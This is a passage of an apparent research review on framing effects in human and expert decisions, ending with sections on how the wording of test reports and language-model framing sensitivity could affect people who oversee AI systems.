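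The thoughts people list might only justify a choice already made, so Wall and colleagues then controlled the order of the thoughts. In a second experiment, 534 people had to list arguments for one program before the other. Some followed the order that the frame normally encourages (the sure option first in the gain frame, the gamble first in the loss frame), and others followed the reverse. The regression results imply a framing gap of about 41 points in the normal order and 17 in the reverse order. A later experiment with a more emotional version of the problem, about children with Ebola, implies gaps of about 38 and 15 points.

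*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers on this and other kinds of choice, such as whether to take a smaller reward now or a larger one later. Frames changed the order of people's queries (d = 0.34), and the order and content of the queries partly explained the frame's effect on choice. Changing the order reduced that effect from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39, and each figure is based on about 1,700 participants. For a choice between two options, this is roughly a fall from 40 percentage points to just under 20.

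The reduction is probably real, but it may overstate how much the technique helps in ordinary use. The effect of 0.92 is much larger than general samples usually show, possibly because the comparison group in Wall and colleagues' experiments was told to argue in the order the frame already encouraged. When people listed thoughts freely in the first experiment, the gap was 16 points, about the same as with the reverse order in the second. For the emotional version, the free-listing gap was 30 points, so the reverse order does look helpful there. A fair test would compare the reverse order with no instruction.

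The remaining gap suggests that the frame still has some influence. Wall and colleagues had predicted this, because people find it hard to suppress the order in which thoughts naturally come to them. Someone told to argue for the gamble first may already have thought of the people who will be saved.

Query theory might also explain why listing advantages and disadvantages gave such uneven results. People who fill in a list after reading the frame may already have a favorite, and may find it harder to think of entries for the other option. It might help more to ask them to begin with the case for whichever option seems less appealing at first. They could do this without knowing which option the wording favors.

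Prior opinions also seem to affect whether a label changes the order of people's arguments. In *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) described the same charge on products as either a carbon "tax" or a carbon "offset". According to Wall and colleagues, the label changed the order of Republicans' arguments but not of Democrats'. Democrats may have supported the charge whatever its name, and so had reasons ready under either label. A professional's settled view may similarly protect against framing, but that helps only if the view is sound.

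### When accountability helps

Professionals often have to justify their decisions, which could make them more careful than people in an anonymous experiment. But Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied accountability since the 1980s, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that only carefully designed ones make people more self-critical.

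His 1999 review with Jennifer Lerner sets out the conditions under which it is most likely to help:

| | More likely to help | Less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must justify | how they reached the decision | how the decision turned out |
| When they learn of it | before forming a view | after committing to one |
| The audience's views | unknown | known |

People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. People who don't know the audience's views and haven't yet taken a position have to anticipate objections from several points of view. Tetlock adds that the audience should be one the person respects. Outcomes are a poor basis for accountability because a sound decision can turn out badly, and people who fear blame may choose whichever option is easiest to defend.

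Thinking harder doesn't always improve a decision. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, summarizes a 1992 study by Simonson and Nye as showing that accountability reduces bias when people know the right answer or can find it with more effort. When no answer is clearly right, people tend to pick the one that is easier to justify, and accountability can make some biases worse, such as the tendency to choose a middle option because it looks like a reasonable compromise.

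In the disease problem, whether trying harder can help depends on whether a person has seen one frame or both. The two programs save the same number of people on average, so someone who has seen only the loss frame can't find the right answer through more effort, and may decide that a chance of saving everyone is easier to defend than 400 certain deaths. Seeing both frames at least makes it possible to discover that the answers should match.

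### Justifying a choice between frames

Vieider tested accountability on 166 volunteers in Rotterdam, with an average age of about 22, and showed them both frames on the same page. In the gain frame, they received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25% chance of another €20. In the loss frame, they received €40 and chose between giving up €15 and a 75% chance of losing €20. Both sure options leave €25, and both gambles give a 25% chance of ending with €40 and otherwise leave €20.

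Some participants knew that their answers were anonymous, while others expected to explain them in an interview. Those who expected an interview took almost seven minutes longer over the full questionnaire. Vieider also varied whether the money was hypothetical or real. In the real version, one participant in five had a randomly chosen decision paid out.

| | Chose differently in the two frames | Framing gap for the sure option |
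|---|---|---|
| Anonymous, hypothetical money | 56% | 28 points |
| Anonymous, real money | 52% | 19 points |
| Interview expected, hypothetical money | 40% | 26 points |
| Interview expected, real money | 37% | −5 points |

The interview reduced the share of people who chose differently in the two frames from 54% to 38% overall, a statistically significant drop. Real money barely changed this share. Vieider concluded that accountability, unlike incentives, makes people more consistent.

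The framing gap shows a different pattern because it measures only net movement in the predicted direction. Among people playing for hypothetical money, the interview barely changed the gap. Real money cut it from 27 points to 8 across anonymous and interviewed participants combined, though this difference narrowly misses statistical significance. The gap shrank mainly because people gambled less in the loss frame when they could lose real money. Each of the four gaps in the table has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the experiment can't establish whether accountability or money helps more.

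More than a third of the people who expected an interview still answered inconsistently, even though both versions were on the same page. Because they could compare the versions, the result doesn't show that accountability reduces the framing effect for someone who reads only one.

Experiments that asked people to justify a choice after reading one frame have produced conflicting results. Miller and Fagley (1991) are usually cited for the claim that justification reduces the framing effect, and Woodhead describes their experiment as a success. LeBoeuf and Shafir are more skeptical of the results. When participants gave no rationale, framing affected choices on two problems but not on several others, including some that normally show an effect. When participants gave a rationale, framing affected choices on only one problem, which had shown no effect without a rationale. The experiment can't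 establish that justification reduces framing effects on problems that showed little effect without it.

In a 1994 experiment by the psychologist Kazuhisa Takemura, participants who justified their choice showed no framing effect. In Takemura's 1993 experiment, 54% of those who justified their choice gambled in the gain frame and 81% in the loss frame. A majority gambled in each frame, so Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect, and Vieider cites both experiments as evidence that accountability reduces the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly count the 1993 result as a framing effect. The 27-point gap is as large as the usual effect in general samples.

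In Sieck and Yates (1997), one group wrote about why their choice was the smart thing to do before making it, and another knew only that they would have to write about it afterwards. Expecting to write did not remove the framing effect in the disease problem. Woodhead reports that writing first did remove it, but LeBoeuf and Shafir report that a gap of 18 points remained and that these participants had to contemplate the problem for 50 minutes. Neither procedure removed the effect in a second problem, about a scholarship.

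Few professionals could spend 50 minutes on each decision for such an uncertain benefit. LeBoeuf and Shafir also suggest that the delay itself may have helped by distracting people from the original wording.

Not all of these experiments test accountability in Tetlock's sense, because writing a reason on a questionnaire doesn't necessarily make people expect a critical audience. LeBoeuf and Shafir's students may have thought that nobody would question their answers, so a more demanding audience might have reduced the framing effect more. Sieck and Yates's experiment comes closer to testing accountability in this sense, because some participants expected to explain themselves, and they still showed the framing effect.

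### Incentives and professional audiences

Other evidence on incentives is also mixed. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite earlier experiments in which people with a financial incentive to choose well were as susceptible to framing as people without one. In the conference-fee experiment, PhD students responded to the word "penalty" even though $50 of real money was at stake. Vieider warns that in many experiments, an apparent benefit of money may come from accountability, because participants often receive their winnings directly from the experimenter, who can see what they chose.

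Few studies have tested whether accountability reduces framing effects in experts. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiments answered anonymously, and the Geneva doctors only had to return a survey. Judges normally write reasons that a higher court can review, and auditors answer to clients, colleagues and outside readers of the accounts. Their ordinary decisions might therefore show a smaller effect than their answers to a questionnaire.

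But ordinary accountability often doesn't meet the conditions under which it helps. A junior doctor usually knows what the senior one thinks, and an auditor knows what the client hopes to hear. The wording of a report can also reveal the audience's view, especially if the report's writer will also review the decision. Accountability could then make a professional more likely to follow the frame, because that would be the easiest choice to defend.

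## Does giving both descriptions remove the effect?

The usual advice is to state both figures. Gigerenzer suggests that a doctor who doesn't want to hint at a recommendation can say that 90% of patients are alive five years after surgery and 10% are dead. He argues that this makes the message neutral, and that framing effects tend to disappear when people have full information. PIF, a British health information organization, lists similar guidance, with the example of a treatment that succeeds for 97 patients out of 100 and fails for 3.

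If everyone reads the same text, wording can't cause differences between readers. One benefit is that two patients with the same prospects no longer get different impressions from different doctors. But the shared text may still push everyone toward the same option, and its writer has to choose which figure to put first and which words to use with it.

### Order and wording still matter

The same two Israeli psychologists have found different effects of order in different experiments. In *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) asked 155 people at a train station whether they would recommend a driving instructor. Some read only that 85% of the instructor's students pass their first test, some read only that 15% fail it, and others read both figures in one order or the other. The framing effect was d = 0.62 with one figure and d = 0.52 with both, so changing which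 figure came first had nearly as much effect as changing which figure was shown.

Kreiner and Gamliel (2015), in *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin*, found a much larger reduction among 400 online participants, who judged ground beef and a basketball player. Stating both figures cut the effect from 0.93 to 0.16 in writing and from 1.18 to 0.09 in speech. They call this a replication of their earlier findings, although the earlier comparison of written descriptions had found almost no reduction. Across the three comparisons, the effect averaged about 0.9 with one figure and 0.25 with both. Giving both figures therefore probably removes most of the attribute framing effect, but each estimate has a margin of error of around 0.4, so the size of any remaining effect is unclear.

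The remaining effect is clearer in risky choices. DeKay's replication found that a framing effect persists even when the text describes both options completely. A conference poster by DeKay and Dou (2024), *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, compares this result with their two earlier samples. With complete descriptions, the effect was about half the standard size. It was statistically significant in both adult samples but not among the students, only 38 of whom saw the complete versions. Gigerenzer wrote in 2014, when the evidence on complete descriptions came mostly from small studies.

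The complete descriptions in these experiments differ slightly from what Gigerenzer recommends. In the gain version, 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, which gives both numbers but only in terms of saving. A version in which 200 will be saved and 400 will die uses both kinds of wording and might leave a smaller effect.

### Which frame does the combined version resemble?

In the Geneva surveys, 69.8% of doctors who read the drug trial's survival, mortality and relative figures together rated the new drug better, compared with 68.3% of those who read only the mortality figures and 51.8% of those who read only the survival figures. Among patients who read the combined version, the share was similar, at 71.2%. The researchers concluded that absolute mortality was the least biased single format, and that survival figures made people too pessimistic about the drug.

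Readers of the combined version may have compromised between three impressions instead of settling on the mortality figures. That version also gave the drug's one-third reduction in mortality, and 93.8% of doctors who read only that figure preferred the new drug. The average of the three separate results is 71.3% for doctors and 69.3% for patients, within two points of the combined version's result in each group. If readers did compromise, a text that gave only survival and mortality would have produced a result of about 60%, halfway between the results for each alone. The surveys didn't include such a text, so they can't show which explanation is right.

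Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, came closer to testing the usual advice. They used the lung cancer data but named neither the disease nor the treatments. When patients saw both survival and mortality at one month, one year and five years, they preferred radiation, which people usually choose after reading mortality alone. When the data covered six time points, both patients and physicians preferred surgery, which survival wording usually favors.

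The change from three time points to six isn't an equivalence framing effect, because the longer version contains more facts. But it shows that someone who gives both figures can still influence the choice by deciding how many dates to include. Radiation has the higher survival rate at the end of treatment and at one year, while surgery has the higher rate at five years. If most of the added dates came after surgery's rate had become the higher one, the longer version would have shown surgery ahead more often. Macchi and Zulato's non-overlapping death figures may have favored surgery in the same way. Mazur and Hickam judged which frame the choices resembled by comparing them with earlier studies, which gives weaker evidence than randomly assigning people to each version.

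In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) did assign the versions randomly. They analyzed responses from 404 first-year medical students in China, who considered a more dangerous operation. Of every 100 patients, 50 survived surgery and 40 were alive after five years, while all 100 survived radiation and 20 were alive after five years. Students rated their preference from 1 (certain of radiation) to 6 (certain of surgery), either as a cancer patient or as a doctor advising one.

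Among the advisers, the average was 3.41 with survival figures, 2.16 with mortality figures and 3.03 with both. Peng and colleagues found no significant difference between the combined and survival versions, but the combined average lies about 70% of the way from mortality to survival. With roughly 70 students per version, the data are consistent with the combined version having either the same effect as the survival version or an intermediate effect closer to survival than to mortality. Wording had much less effect on students who chose for themselves, whose averages ranged only from 2.28 to 2.64. This is more evidence against the idea that acting for someone else protects people from framing, although the students in the doctor role had barely begun their training.

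In *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002) showed survival curves, mortality curves or both to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. According to Peng and colleagues, people who saw only mortality curves were less likely to want preventive surgery than those in either of the other groups.

| Experiment | Who chose | Combined version came closer to |
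|---|---|---|
| Geneva surveys (relative figure included) | doctors and patients | mortality |
| Mazur and Hickam, three time points | patients | mortality |
| Mazur and Hickam, six time points | patients and physicians | survival |
| Peng and colleagues | medical students | survival |
| Armstrong and colleagues | people awaiting jury duty | survival |

Nobody can therefore predict from the general advice which description will influence readers more when a text gives both. The numbers, the amount of detail and the other figures on the page probably all affect this.

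### There is no neutral description to check against

The Geneva researchers treated responses to the combined version as the closest available measure of what people really thought. They acknowledged that every response was equally valid on its face, since each wording was accurate, but argued that the best answer is the one a person reaches after considering all the information. This ideal is sensible, though reading three figures in a mailed questionnaire is a poor substitute for careful reflection. Calling survival figures "pessimistic" means only that they produced lower ratings than the combined version.

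A Norwegian trial used a similar benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion about which frame was best. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, recruited 1,528 people through a television health program and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure. Without medication, 70 in 1,000 such men would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. With medication, which was assumed to cut the risk by a fifth, the number would be 56. Participants first decided whether to take the drug after seeing one presentation or no information. They decided again after seeing all the presentations and more detail about the condition and its treatment.

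| First presentation | Would take the drug at first | Would take it after seeing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Number who escape disease | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Number who get disease | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Number who get disease each year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| No information | 80.3% | 52.6% |

After seeing the full information, 46.9% of all participants chose the drug, a smaller share than in any group initially. The initial share under positive wording was closest to this result overall, but in Geneva the share under negative wording was closest. The added detail could itself have put people off the drug, so the second decision doesn't isolate the effect of combining the frames or identify a neutral midpoint between them. If the fuller version is the right standard, both frames made people too willing to choose the drug.

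The groups' second decisions also differed by more than chance would easily explain, even though everyone had seen the same information by then. The gap between the first two groups was 6 points (with a margin of error of about 7), down from 10.5. A first impression may therefore persist after a reader has seen the other description, for example when a professional hears one figure from a colleague and reads the full report later.

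Carling and colleagues also tried to judge decisions by people's own values. Before showing any figures, they asked participants how important it was to avoid disease, side effects and the inconvenience of treatment. People who cared more about avoiding disease, relative to the drawbacks, were more likely to choose the drug however the figures were presented.

This check can reveal when a presentation confuses people so much that their choices no longer reflect their values. It is much less useful for finding a bias that affects everyone, because the score has no cutoff for how much someone must care about disease before the drug is the right choice. If a frame made people at every score more willing to take the drug, their choices could still follow their values closely.

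More general methods have the same problem. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of identifying risky choices that people could improve: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are in their choices, and checking whether the same pattern appears in a related task where it is objectively a mistake. The methods identified different choices and had conflicting implications for which attitudes to risk are legitimate.

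Comprehension is easier to check because factual questions have right answers. People in Armstrong and colleagues' experiment answered questions about the graphs more accurately when they saw survival curves, alone or with mortality curves, than when they saw mortality curves alone. But *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, which tested ways of presenting a person's risk of dying, suggests that people may understand the numbers less well in positive wording, even though they like it more. Comprehension tests can rule out a confusing presentation, but they don't support using the same frame in every case. Two people can also understand the same figures and respond differently to the wording.

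### Frequencies, pictures and tables

One alternative is to give natural frequencies with a common denominator, such as 6 deaths in 100 with the old drug and 4 in 100 with the new one. This helps readers who would otherwise see only a relative reduction or have to compare "1 in 17" with "1 in 25". *Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions*, a commentary on two trials, concludes that frequencies can be easy to understand and can lead to choices that fit people's values.

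But a frequency can still be framed positively or negatively. Carling and colleagues gave all their figures per 1,000 people and still found a framing gap. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami (2013), in *On avoiding framing effects in experienced decision makers*, also found one among 60 senior police officers with an average of nearly 16 years' service. The officers judged a fictional technique for predicting which known terror suspects would attack. Each officer saw two descriptions a week apart, one giving the 91 in 100 attackers it had correctly identified and the other giving the 9 in 100 it had missed. Those who read numbers thought the technique was more accurate, and were more likely to recommend it, when they read the positive description.

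Officers who saw icon arrays showed no such effect. An icon array is a grid of symbols, here 100 circles, with identified and missed attackers in different colors. The difference between the numerical and visual formats was statistically significant for perceived accuracy (p < 0.001), which makes this some of the better evidence that changing the format can help experienced professionals. The result needs replication, though, because the study included only 60 officers and one scenario.

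The arrays probably helped because they showed both outcomes, whichever one the caption mentioned. In another of Gamliel and Kreiner's experiments, pie charts that highlighted only the passing or only the failing students barely reduced the framing effect (d = 0.94, compared with 1.08 for text). When the text mentioned both outcomes and the chart gave them equal prominence, the effect was slightly reversed and no longer significant (d = −0.25). But that text said only that "some" students pass and "some" fail, so the experiment didn't test a chart alongside both percentages.

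Even a balanced picture can leave out something a decision maker needs. Neither version of the police problem said how often the technique flagged suspects who weren't planning an attack. A full outcome table would show this. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 suspects would attack, and that the technique flags 9 of them along with a fifth of the others (these figures are invented):

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
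|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 792 | 793 |

The technique catches 90% of attackers, but only about 4% of the people it flags would attack. An officer who saw this table might reject a technique that looked excellent under either original description. The facts missing from those descriptions could matter much more than the choice between "identified" and "missed".

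More numbers can also make a report harder to understand. In *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, van de Water, van Kleef and colleagues (2020) describe two experiments that they rated as low quality. In one, people found a benefit more confusing when they saw it in four formats together than in one. In the other, people who saw a picture of survivors alone reported the total chance of survival more accurately than people whose picture also showed deaths and their causes, but they were no better at reporting how much a treatment added to that chance. Repeating one result in several formats also makes a page longer without adding facts, whereas a table of different outcomes at least adds information.

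### Fixed formats and restating the figures

An organization can also fix the format before anyone knows the results. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* recommends giving the number of people who would die first, then restating it once as survivors, for example "2 in 1,000" followed by "998 out of 1,000". Under such a rule, a drug company couldn't switch from survival to mortality to make a particular result look better. Readers who knew the rule would also have no reason to treat the wording as a hint. Doctors could no longer use the wording to hint at their opinion, but they could state it openly.

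A fixed format doesn't make the description neutral. If every report leads with deaths, a drug that saves two lives per 100 patients will probably still look more impressive where deaths are rare. The format would also have to fix the period covered, the number of dates and perhaps the question that follows. Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner report in *The Role of Attention in Framing* that whether a question is worded positively or negatively can weaken attribute framing. The main benefit of a fixed format is that the writer can't choose the frame to suit the result. No experiment appears to have compared decisions based on fixed formats with those based on formats that writers chose freely.

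Standards also need enforcement. Since 2010, the CONSORT guideline for reporting randomized trials has recommended giving both absolute and relative effects for outcomes such as death. But most of the 875 trials in the review of major journals gave no absolute risk reduction, though some predate the recommendation.

The remaining option is to ask decision makers to restate the figures themselves, though the evidence for this is mixed. Garcia-Retamero and Dhami cite a 1996 experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when people saw an explanation of why the two descriptions were equivalent. They also list describing the problem to another person as a way to reduce the effect. But Chick, Reyna and Corbin trained people to work out the missing half of each description, and the framing effect remained.

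Restating the figures is more promising as a check on understanding. Someone who wrongly adds the cumulative deaths in the lung cancer problem gets 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. If asked how many patients are still alive after five years, that person would get minus eight and would probably reread the figures.

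## What follows for technically expert people who oversee AI systems?

People who approve, review or stop what an AI system does often have strong technical training but rely on test results that someone else has summarized. No published experiment seems to have given engineers or safety reviewers the same results in two equivalent wordings and compared their decisions. The nearest evidence comes from laypeople who chose or used an AI system, and from doctors who read an algorithm's prognosis.

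### Accuracy rates and error rates

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people online to choose an AI system for use in medicine, hiring, lending or criminal justice. The three systems were 75% accurate and fully transparent, 85% accurate and partly transparent, and 95% accurate and not transparent at all. Some participants read these accuracy rates, and others read the matching error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

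The wording had no significant effect on which system people chose. The odds of preferring a more accurate system were 1.23 times as high when people read error rates as when they read accuracy rates, and the data are consistent with a ratio from 0.88 to 1.72. Mortality wording doubled the odds that a Geneva doctor would rate the new drug better, and this range makes an effect that large unlikely here. People who read accuracy rates saw their chosen system as more competent and trusted it more, but only by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

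This is reassuring mainly about choices between systems. Everyone had to pick one of three systems, and all three were described in the same words, so any boost from the word "accuracy" went to every option. An overseer often has to decide whether a single system is good enough. A small rise in trust could matter more in that decision, because the overseer can also reject the system.

Wording might also affect how closely people check an AI's advice. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had 175 university students classify images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended an answer for each image, and for one kind of image its answer was always wrong. The students then classified more images without the AI. These were their error rates on the kind of image that the AI got wrong:

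| What students read about the AI | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors afterwards, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors protects people more than emphasizing accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the two wordings didn't differ significantly. The gap between them during the assisted phase was 7 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. The only groups that differed significantly were the one shown the error wording and the one shown no figure, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

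The students' estimates also fit poorly with the idea that describing an AI by its accuracy hides its mistakes. Those who had read "80% correct" later guessed that the AI was wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who had read "20% wrong". It was actually wrong 17% of the time.

Earlier experiments don't settle the matter. Kim and Song told people that an AI had either 80% accuracy or a 20% error rate. Hunsicker and colleagues report that people accepted its recommendations more often after the accuracy wording, while Vicente and Matute report no difference between the wordings. The two reports may describe different measures, or different papers by Kim and Song. In both accounts, people accepted the most advice when they had no performance figure, so giving a figure may matter more than how it is worded.

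### Oncologists and a prognostic algorithm

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 practicing American oncologists read about three patients with advanced lung cancer. For each patient, they estimated life expectancy and said whether they would recommend palliative care and advance care planning, a discussion of the patient's wishes for future treatment. They then saw a prediction from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again.

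The prediction gave a life expectancy in months (such as 18 to 24), a comparison with the doctor's other patients (such as "an intermediate prognosis"), or both. A doctor can't convert a comparison into months without knowing how long the other patients are likely to live, so the formats aren't equivalent and the experiment doesn't test description invariance.

| Information from the algorithm | Estimates within a third of the benchmark |
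|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Comparison with other patients | 57% |
| Months | 82% |
| Both | 88% |

The large improvement with months is unsurprising, because the range that doctors saw was centered on the benchmark. More interestingly, the doctors changed only about 1% of their recommendations after seeing the algorithm's output, whatever its format.

Experts' decisions may still depend on how information is presented. These doctors had committed to a recommendation moments earlier, and they already recommended palliative care for 94% of the patients with a poor prognosis, which left little room for change, though the figure was only 43% for the patient with a good prognosis. An overseer who reads the summary first has no earlier decision to stick to. If anything, the result suggests that overseers should examine a system and write down a provisional view before they read its summary.

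### An invented safety report

Suppose an update raises the share of safety tests that an AI system passes from 96% to 98%. These figures are invented. The failure rate falls from 4% to 2%, so failures have halved. Two engineers could describe this result as follows:

- "Failures fell by half, and the system now passes 98% of tests."
- "The pass rate rose by two percentage points, and the system still fails 2% of tests."

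Both sentences are true, and a reader can derive either from the other because each determines the old and new rates. Evidence from other fields suggests that the first would get more approvals.

It describes the change in terms of failures. Because failures are rare, the improvement looks large, as one did to the Geneva doctors who compared two small death rates. It also describes the system's current performance in terms of passes, the more favorable label.

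The wording that favors approval therefore depends on the decision. Failure rates should favor approval if the overseer is judging whether the update is better than the old version, while a pass rate should do so if the question is whether the system is safe enough to release. A writer who wants approval can use both kinds of rate in one sentence without saying anything false.

Both descriptions also leave out facts that should matter more than their wording, such as the number of tests. If each version was run on a separate random sample of 100 tests, failures fell from four to two. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 percentage points, so the drop could easily be luck. With 1,000 tests each, the margin is about 1.5 points, which is smaller than the 2-point difference.

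Both sentences also leave out which tests the system fails. Suppose both versions took the same 1,000 tests, and the update fixed 35 of the 40 failures but introduced 15 new ones. The total would still fall to 20, but an overseer might reject the update if the new failures were more dangerous than the old ones.

### Why more reviewers need not help

An organization could have three people review each report and adopt the majority's judgment. This helps with mistakes that differ between reviewers, since two careful reviewers can outvote a careless one, but not when the same wording biases all three in the same direction.

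If each reviewer approves with probability p, the chance that at least two of three approve is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The first term is the chance that all three approve, and the second is the chance that exactly two do. The Geneva surveys give realistic values for p, since 51.8% of doctors rated the new drug better after reading survival figures and 68.3% did after reading mortality figures. If reviewers approved reports at those rates, the results would be:

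| Rule for approval | First wording | Second wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 51.8% | 68.3% | 16.5 points |
| Majority of three | 52.7% | 76.2% | 23.5 points |
| Majority of nine | 54.4% | 87.9% | 33.5 points |
| All three must approve | 13.9% | 31.9% | 18.0 points |

Adding reviewers makes the outcome more predictable, but the wording still influences it. Requiring unanimity makes approval much rarer, which may be desirable for dangerous systems, but the gap between wordings is still slightly larger than with one reviewer.

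The calculation assumes that all the reviewers read the same wording, are equally likely to approve, and vote independently. It also equates rating a drug as better with approving a system, though the two are only loosely comparable. If the reviewers always agreed, a panel would behave like a single reviewer and the gap would stay at 16.5 points. Discussion could shrink the gap if someone restated the figures, or preserve it if everyone repeated the wording they had read. It is hard to predict which would happen, as it was with the pairs and groups in earlier framing experiments.

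A panel of three that decides by majority widens small gaps between wordings when individual approval rates are between about 21% and 79%, so the problem is worst when reviewers are divided. Outside that range, the panel narrows small gaps. For example, if wording moved individual approval from 90% to 97%, the panel's approval rate would only move from 97.2% to 99.7%.

Giving the reviewers different wordings works better than giving them all the same one. If two read the first wording and one reads the second, the majority approves 60.9% of the time. If the split is reversed, it approves 69.1% of the time. This 8-point gap is half the gap for a single reviewer. Mixing the wordings prevents the report's writer from pushing the whole panel in one direction, though it doesn't reveal the right approval rate. It would also give the reviewers an obvious reason to compare their reports.

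### Can an AI assistant strip out the frame?

Several experiments from 2026 give reason to doubt that a language model would respond only to the numbers if an overseer asked it to read the report and advise on the decision. Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact rates may be out of date.

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers or legal rights. Each decision appeared with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of a good outcome, and was worded as a gain ("80% chance of success"), as a loss ("20% chance of not succeeding") and neutrally. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

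Switching between gain and loss wording changed the models' answers in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. Most changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the wording changed from gain to loss. An assistant with this pattern would seldom give two overseers opposite answers, but it could encourage one to go ahead and leave the other in doubt.

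Training models in mathematical reasoning seems to reduce framing effects on some problems. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff and were largely insensitive to whether the choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models were much more sensitive to this, even more than the people were.

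That result is less relevant to description invariance than it first appears. The formula for consistency gives a perfect score to a model that chooses one gamble in the gain version and the other in the loss version. That scoring makes sense if the loss version turned possible winnings into equal debts, since the gamble that wins more on average would then lose more. But winning $100 and losing $100 are different outcomes, while the two versions of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

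Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show how much the task matters. It was among the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' experiment, but it changed its answer in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. Calculation can identify the gamble with the higher average payoff, but it can't determine whether a 60% chance of success justifies a particular treatment. Human experts' knowledge likewise seems to help most when it supplies an answer. An assistant that is good at mathematics may therefore still be sensitive to wording when an approval depends on judgment.

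**More information.** Overseers and their assistants can usually read more than a summary. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, let six models open cards about the cost, timing, reliability and other features of two options before choosing between them. The options resembled those in the disease problem. These were the gaps, in percentage points, between the shares of safe choices under gain and loss wording:

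| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Information narrowed the gap in most models, but GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it started with. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge a less encouraging explanation for the improvement in the others, which is that most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so the cards could only affect its choices under loss wording, where safe choices rose from 38% to 96%. Its gap may have closed because the cards made the safe option look clearly better, not because it had learned to ignore the wording. The prompt's format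 also changed when cards became available.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students. Among decisions made after opening at most one card, safe choices were 19 percentage points more common in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. Among decisions made after opening more cards, there was no clear difference. But the students chose how many cards to open, so more careful students may have opened more. They also always saw the gain scenarios first, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics. The experiment therefore can't show that extra information protects people from framing effects.

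The wording of a problem can affect an assistant even when it gives the same answer in both frames. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice, a probability for each option and a confidence score for other software to use. They ran a standard framing problem and an edited version of it, with 500 responses in each frame.

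| | Chose the sure option: gain, loss | Average confidence: gain, loss | Change in the gamble's probability under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problem | 100%, 97% | about 90%, 16–25% | up 34 points |
| Edited problem | 100%, 100% | 32–43%, 57–60% | down 11 points |

Wording could determine whether a human overseer sees a case at all, even if it never changes the model's preferred option. Suppose an organization's software passes a decision to a human reviewer whenever the model's confidence is below 50%. Going by these averages, the reviewer would see the standard problem only in loss wording and the edited problem only in gain wording. Someone who checked only the model's choices would miss this and conclude that wording hardly mattered.

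The reversal between the two problems is also a reason not to test an assistant on famous examples. On another task, Jev answered a well-known probability question correctly in all 500 responses, but got an edited version wrong in all 500.

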